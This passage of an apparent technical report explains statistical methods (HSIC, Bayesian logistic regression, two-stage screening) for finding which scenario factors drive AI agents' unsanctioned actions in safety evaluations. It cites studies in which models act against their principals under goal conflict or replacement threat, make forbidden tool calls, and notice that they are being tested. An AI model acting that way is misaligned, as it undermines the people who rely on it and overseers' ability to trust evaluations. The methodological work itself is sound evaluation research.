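odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

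Each value of each factor F has its own coefficient c, and each combination of model and environment has its own intercept b. The regression is Bayesian, so every coefficient starts with a probability distribution centred on zero, which the data update. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%.

| Factors | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stated goal; conflict between the AI's goal and the company's | Among the largest effects; 92% of the clear effects were increases, as expected |
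| Instructions against misaligned actions; instructions to act independently or to consult humans | Among the largest effects, mostly in the expected direction |
| Threat to the AI; whether humans can supposedly read its reasoning | Direction less consistent |
| Human review of actions; whether the action would achieve its aim | Direction still less consistent; large effects less common |
| Amount of irrelevant content | Direction depends on the developer |
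| Reasoning instructions; date of the scenario | Not among the largest effects |
| Name of the tag around the model's reasoning | Very small |

The first, third and fourth rows contain the six factors that Järviniemi and colleagues call strategic because they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. These six explained slightly more than the other six. Their share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

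Sensitivity to goal conflict tended to grow with capability, but much of this came from one environment. In it, a user asks the AI to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and not sending the email counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead, which may be reasonable behaviour. When the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of a stated goal and a goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

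Irrelevant content made Anthropic's models behave worse and Meta's behave better. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's. A regression with one coefficient for all models would average these effects and could show little effect overall. An HSIC test on the pooled runs would have the same problem, so analysts should also apply either method to each model separately.

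The researchers tested for interactions only once, in an exploratory test of whether the action's chance of success mattered more in certain conditions, and found nothing significant. They also repeated some configurations 30 times to estimate how much of the behaviour was predictable. In the few cases they checked, a regression on the 12 factors plus details specific to each environment explained about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often explained much less. Interactions could account for the gap, as could details that neither regression included. Curved effects of single factors can't, because each factor value already has its own coefficient.

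The results may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers adjusted the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared. Some models also noticed that they were in a test. A judge found possible signs of this in 35% of 54,398 transcripts from models whose reasoning was available, and nearly all of them came from three Claude 4.5 models.

### Circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to change them. Such changes can lead to *circular analysis*, in which the tester's design of an experiment helps produce its result.

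Suppose a threat of replacement has no effect on an agent, which acts unsafely in 4% of runs with or without the threat. A tester who doesn't know this writes 20 versions of a scenario, all containing the threat, and runs each 50 times. By chance, the worst version will show an unsafe rate of about 10%. The tester keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and gets about 4%, so the threat seems to have more than doubled the rate.

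Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would expose this error, but new runs don't help if the tester has selected a real peculiarity of the scenario. Some wordings may lead to unsafe outputs only in combination with a threat, and a tester who always includes a threat while revising the scenario will tend to keep those wordings. The threat then has a real effect in the final scenario, but a much smaller one in scenarios that weren't selected this way.

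As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly drawn combinations of factors, aiming to raise the average rate over all combinations, and picked the models for these trials at random. They had also registered their main questions and analysis in advance. However, to get more unsanctioned behaviour, they included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%. They acknowledge that the trials therefore gave more feedback about these conditions, which could favour changes that work best when the conditions are present.

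### Eighteen comparisons of system prompts

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether the system prompt affects an agent's use of tools. They gave six models harmful requests in six fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. They counted a run as unsafe if a program with fixed rules found that the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. The table gives the unsafe rates, based on about 756 runs per cell. The last column was calculated for this report from those rates, using equality kernels and treating the system prompt as a three-valued factor.

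| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Tool encouragement | Normalised HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 0.04 |

Comparing each pair of prompts for each model gave 18 tests. All 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, and 16 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to 0.0028. The other two compared the neutral prompt with tool encouragement, for Claude (p = 0.007) and Kimi (p = 0.017).

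Cartagena and Teixeira used a z-test for two proportions, and the square of its statistic is Pearson's chi-squared. HSIC with equality kernels is equivalent to chi-squared for two-valued variables, so an HSIC permutation test on each pair would have given almost the same p-values. These 18 comparisons are therefore the closest published results to HSIC tests on unsafe outputs.

The z-test treats the three repeats of each configuration as independent, which can make p-values too small. With only one run kept per configuration, 13 of the 16 results remained significant, including all six comparisons between the neutral prompt and the safety instructions.

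The HSIC values for DeepSeek and Claude are about equal, although encouraging tool use made DeepSeek safer and Claude less safe. Even the direction of the effect can mislead readers who don't examine the runs. With encouragement, the share of DeepSeek's runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and such runs are safe by definition. Among runs with at least one tool call, DeepSeek was safe 14% of the time with the neutral prompt and 22% with encouragement, a much smaller improvement than the overall one.

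The error rate of the labels depended on the factor. On legitimate requests, the fixed rules wrongly flagged 1.8% of runs with the neutral prompt and 7.7% with tool encouragement. None of Claude's control runs was flagged, so these errors can't explain Claude's result, but they could contribute to small differences in other models.

### HSIC as a regression test

HSIC and regression have more in common than their formulas suggest. Edelmann and Goeman (2022), in *A Regression Perspective on Generalized Distance Covariance and the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion*, start from a model in which the output of run i is

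yᵢ = μ + τV(xᵢ) + normal noise

V is a random function of the factor whose covariance is the kernel k, so runs with similar factor values tend to have similar values of V. The null hypothesis is that τ is zero and the factor has no effect. They prove that the *locally most powerful* test, the one whose power rises fastest as the effect grows from zero, uses the statistic

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yᵢ − μ)(yⱼ − μ)

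If we replace the unknown μ with the average output, this is HSIC with a linear kernel on the output. For goal conflict, yᵢ − μ adds up to 24 − 16 = 8 over the runs with a conflict and 8 − 16 = −8 over the runs without one. With an equality kernel on the factor, the double sum is 8² + (−8)² = 128, and dividing by 400² gives 0.0008. This is half the earlier HSIC of 0.0016 because the linear kernel represents the label with one feature instead of two.

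Normal noise describes a 0/1 label poorly, but Edelmann and Goeman extend the theorem to other regression models. In logistic regression, μ becomes each run's predicted probability of being unsafe if the factor has no effect. The statistic also gains a second term, but shuffling the factor doesn't change that term if every value of the factor has a similarity of 1 to itself.

This also lets a tester pool data from several models. The tester can first fit a regression that predicts the unsafe label from the AI model, the environment and all factors except the one being tested. The test then uses those predictions in place of μ to measure what the factor being tested adds. Shuffling that factor's values within each combination of model and environment gives a p-value.

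Edelmann and Goeman show that HSIC is a sum of squared correlations between directions in the two feature spaces, weighted toward directions with more variation. The classical F-test in linear regression weights all directions equally. The F-test stops working when there are as many directions as runs, because the regression can then fit any outputs perfectly. HSIC still works because it concentrates on the directions with the most variation, but it is weak at detecting effects in the other directions.

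HSIC with an equality kernel gives rare values very little weight, which matters for one factor in the UK study, the instruction about misaligned actions. This instruction was neutral in 45% of runs, encouraged creativity in 40%, and took each of three cautionary forms in 5%. A gap in the unsafe rate for one cautionary form therefore counts 1/81 as much as an equal gap for the neutral form, whereas in a chi-squared test it counts 1/9 as much. HSIC could rank this factor too low even though the cautionary instructions have some of the largest effects. The OpenTURNS kernel that divides by each category's frequency avoids the problem.

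Edelmann and Goeman leave open which regression model, if any, would make HSIC the most powerful test when the output has a general kernel, such as one for text.

### Choosing between them

For a two-valued factor and a 0/1 label, HSIC and logistic regression usually agree on whether there is an effect. On the email agent's 400 runs, logistic regression gives an odds ratio of 3.3 for goal conflict (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.5). Its p-value is 0.005, the same as the permutation test's. The regression is more useful here because it also gives the direction and size of the effect.

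| Situation | Logistic regression | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an effect | Odds ratio with an interval | Strength without direction |
| Many models and environments | One coefficient with separate intercepts | Shuffling within each combination |
| Number with an unknown pattern | Tester must choose curves or bins | A characteristic kernel can detect any pattern, given enough runs |
| Text as factor or output | Tester must turn it into a few numbers or labels first | A kernel on the text |
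| No unsafe runs for one value of a factor | Odds ratio is zero or infinite unless a prior limits it | Permutation test stays valid |
| Pure interaction | Missed unless the tester includes it | Missed by tests of single factors |

HSIC would have added little to the UK study. Each factor in the study had between two and eight values, and the regression gave each value its own coefficient, so it could already fit any pattern in a single factor. The sample was also so large that a significance test would rule out few factors. For a factor present in half of the 628,653 runs, a simple test would usually detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the unsafe rate.

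For a single model in a single environment, screening is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 188 of 3,093 runs in an environment where an AI manages a company's email. If goal conflict doubled the odds of such behavior, an HSIC or chi-squared test would detect it about 92% of the time. But 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment had no unsanctioned runs. No test can find an influential factor in those, and any odds ratio for them must come from the prior or from other models.

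The case for HSIC is stronger when a factor is free text, when the output is an unlabelled transcript, or when a numerical factor such as context length may be most dangerous in the middle of its range. A regression with a straight-line term for context length would miss the U-shaped relationship in the earlier example, just as correlation does. A regression with a separate coefficient for each length would find it, but the tester has to think of including those coefficients beforehand.

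### Screening on one sample and estimating on another

A tester can use HSIC to choose factors and regression to measure their effects, but the two steps need separate runs. Suppose a factor raises the email agent's unsafe rate from 7.1% to 8.9%. With 800 runs and a 10% level, it passes the screening about a quarter of the time. When it does, the observed gap averages about 4 percentage points, more than twice the true gap of 1.8. A regression on the same runs would repeat the exaggeration. A sequence that avoids it looks like this:

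1. Develop the scenarios on pilot runs with randomly drawn factors, then discard those runs.
2. Collect a screening sample and test every factor with HSIC at a lenient level, such as 10%.
3. Write down which factors go forward, how to label the outputs, and the regression formula, including any interactions.
4. Collect a second sample with new scenarios. Include each chosen two-valued factor in half of the runs, and keep varying the other factors as before.
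5. Fit the regression to the second sample only. Report the odds ratio, interval and unsafe rates for every factor that went forward, including those whose effect has disappeared.

For the email agent's 12 factors, screening first and then testing on a second sample takes more runs than testing every factor on a single sample, and is less likely to detect an effect. A factor that doubles the unsafe rate has about an 88% chance of passing the screening with 800 runs. If four factors go forward, the second sample needs about 1,140 runs for 80% power after a Bonferroni correction. The two stages then take about 1,940 runs in total, and the factor has about a 70% chance of passing both. A single sample of 1,400 runs, with the correction for 12 tests, has an 80% chance of detecting it.

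With so few factors, a tester can instead fit one regression to all the runs and report all 12 odds ratios, as the UK study did. Reporting every estimate avoids selection bias. Two samples make more sense when there are dozens of candidate factors, when the tester decides what to label only after reading the first transcripts, or when the second stage needs expensive human review.

The second sample can also use matched pairs. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. Pairing cancels out differences between scenarios, but the pairs must be written carefully. In an audit of 120 pairs, 87.5% passed all five checks from both reviewers. Many pairs came from the same templates, so Chen and colleagues recalculated their intervals by resampling whole families of templates.

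Their results also show that the choice of output matters. When GLM-4.7-Flash judged whether an action was safe, the critical fact changed the share of "block" verdicts by 58.8 percentage points. When the model could choose its own next action, the same fact changed the rate at which it took the risky action by only 1.7 points. A tester who wants to know what an agent does should therefore label its actions in both samples, even if collecting its safety verdicts is easier.
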